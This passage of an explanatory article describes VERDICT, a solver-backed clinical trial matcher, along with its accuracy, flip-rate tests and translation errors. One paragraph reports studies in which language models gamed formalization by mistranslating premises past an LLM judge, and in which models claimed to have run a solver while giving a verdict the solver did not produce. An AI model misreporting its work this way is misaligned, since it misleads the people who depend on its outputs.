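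The last row shows that VERDICT can declare a patient eligible even when the record leaves some criteria unconfirmed. In one of the paper's examples, a 65-year-old man had symptoms of a blood clot in the lung. The system declared him eligible because he was over 18 and, being male, not pregnant, and it listed 12 other items to confirm at a visit. This default is reasonable for trial screening, where staff examine people before enrolling them, but it would be a bad one for software that prescribes drugs. VERDICT has no third verdict for when the record has too little information to decide.

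### How well VERDICT performs

The researchers tested VERDICT on 552 patient-trial pairs from SIGIR 2016 and 363 from TREC 2021, two public collections of synthetic patients. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of eligible patients a system finds with the share of its matches that are right.

| Collection and language model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver | Another solver-based system |
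|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR, GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 | Not tested |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 | Not tested |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o mini | 0.754 | 0.691 | Not tested |
| TREC, GPT-5 mini | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| TREC, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| TREC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.470 |

VERDICT scored highest with every model, so using formal logic didn't reduce accuracy. Its lead with GPT-4.1 is small enough to be due to chance. The other solver-based system did no better than ordinary prompting, which suggests the gain comes from how VERDICT handles the criteria and the missing data.

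Neither set of labels is ideal. GPT-5 produced the SIGIR labels by judging each pair under five differently worded prompts. A clinician at first disagreed with 15 of the 32 labels in a sample weighted towards hard cases, then decided that 10 of those 15 could be read either way. The disagreements were usually about whether missing information should count against the patient, and the labels, like VERDICT, tended to be lenient. People made the TREC judgements, but the researchers could use only trials that had a compiled formal version, which may have excluded the trials that were hardest to translate.

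A solver's advantage is clearer when the rules for missing data are explicit. The researchers gave language models such rules, applied them to each condition for the models, and asked for the overall verdict. The models gave the verdict required by the rules in only 71% to 81% of cases, whereas a solver given the same values always does.

A very small test also gave encouraging results. One clinician, a co-author of the paper, compared explanations without knowing which system had produced them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation to that of an earlier published matcher in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. Against the researchers' own best direct prompt, VERDICT won 11 cases, tied two and lost three.

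### The pivotal flip rate

The researchers propose a way to test whether the conditions a system calls decisive really are:

pivotal flip rate = decisions that change when the stated conditions change ÷ decisions tested

They took patients whom a system had rejected, had a language model edit each record to remove the stated obstacles, and used another language model to discard bad edits. Then they ran the same system on the remaining records. If a patient's only stated obstacle was a creatinine of 1.4, the edit might lower it to 1.2, and the system should then accept her.

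| System | Flip rate | Rate adjusted after a clinician's audit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56.0% to 95.0%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65.0% to 82.3%) |
| TrialGPT, an earlier matcher | 61.1% | 55.3% (41.4% to 61.4%) |
| Direct prompt that asks for every change needed | 57.7% | 55.8% (44.1% to 66.9%) |
| Direct prompt | 48.9% | 51.4% (39.8% to 67.9%) |
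| ZSPM, another earlier matcher | 26.6% | 24.1% (17.4% to 29.7%) |

A patient who fixed every problem the model cited in response to the direct prompt would still be rejected about half the time. Asking the model to list every necessary change helped only a little.

VERDICT's lead over step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the first column suggests. The clinician judged only 7 of VERDICT's 15 edited records valid, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems, and VERDICT changed its decision on 4 of those 7. After adjustment, VERDICT's interval contains the whole interval for step-by-step reasoning. The paper reports no flip rate for the TREC collection and tests only changes from ineligible to eligible.

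In the formal version of a case, VERDICT's flip rate is 100% by construction, because the solver finds the pivotal conditions by checking that changing them reverses the decision. The rate is below 100% on written records because a language model has to translate the edited text again.

### The guarantee covers only the translation

The solver proves that the decision follows from the conditions it received, but it can't check whether those conditions match what the trial's organisers wrote. In at least four of 40 trials that the researchers audited, the translation lost part of a numerical range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". VERDICT could then classify an 80-year-old as eligible and supply a valid proof.

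In the audit, 94.3% of 348 criteria were fully correct, not counting those incomplete ranges. Most of the errors involved misplaced brackets, "not" or "if". A typical trial has about nine criteria, so if errors were independent, only 59% of trials would be error-free (0.943⁹). Most errors don't affect a given patient, though. The researchers attributed 10 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the TREC labels to translation and 31 to missing information. This count excludes translation errors that happened to produce the expected answer.

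A language model did the auditing and may have missed some errors. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in ways that an LLM judge didn't detect. GPT-5 instead invented assumptions while constructing a proof, an error the researchers could catch by comparing its output at different stages. In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found models that reported a verdict as if they had run the solver, when running it gave a different result. VERDICT avoids this last problem because ordinary software runs the solver.

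*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a partial check that translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, the rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as those that passed. But the test can miss a mistake in the first translation. If "aged 18 to 65" is first translated into logic as "at least 18", it can go back into English as "at least 18" and into logic unchanged, so the two logical versions match. Someone still has to compare the formal criteria with the original text, which is manageable for a trial or a benefit rule because one careful reading serves every later applicant.

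Facts about the individual need to be checked in every case. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) uses a solver to apply the drug-quantity thresholds in sentencing law. In its running example, the defendant hands over 10 grams of MDMA, but the extracted facts give a net weight of 6.0 grams. Both figures could be right if the first includes something other than the drug. The solver applies the threshold to whichever weight it is given.

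### Which decisions suit formal rules

Formal logic works best where written criteria already settle most cases. Arunkumar encoded simplified rules for three American benefits using ten facts each, which gives at most 3,456 possible combinations, few enough for software to check them all. The software can then also identify applicants for whom no change would help, so a letter telling them to reduce their savings would be useless. Depending on the benefit, no change would help in 45% to 86% of the combinations denied for several reasons.

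Parts of banking law are similar. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) encodes financial regulations as conditions, adds the facts of the case, such as a firm's capital ratio, and uses a solver to check whether the firm has broken any of the regulations.

An agency that doesn't want a solver to make its decisions can still use one to check the explanations. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) tests whether the stated reasons and outcome of an eligibility decision are consistent with the law, and identifies the provisions involved if they aren't. If the check fails, the justification is bad, though the decision may still be right. Even when an explanation passes, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision.

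Even precise rules usually contain terms that need judgement. American public housing rules bar a family that owns a home "suitable for occupancy", and a solver can't decide whether a house with a leaking roof is suitable. In the Polish procurement appeals described earlier, a solver could check whether a company had met the filing deadline, but it could hardly determine whether a tender condition was unfair.

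Open-ended diagnosis is poorly suited to a rule-based solver because no one can list all the conditions in advance. A doctor who sees a confused patient has to weigh infection, stroke, drug effects and many other causes, and a finding can make one of them more likely without being necessary for it. The rules must also include every relevant exception. A solver given the creatinine thresholds but no exception for dialysis would prove that the dialysis patient has acute kidney injury.

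A hospital could combine the two approaches by using a solver to check whether a creatinine rise meets the definition and a language model to suggest what caused it. The VERDICT paper warns that a formal proof can make people less careful about the evidence that went into it. Users could easily extend that misplaced trust to the suggested cause, so the screen would have to show clearly which part the solver had derived.
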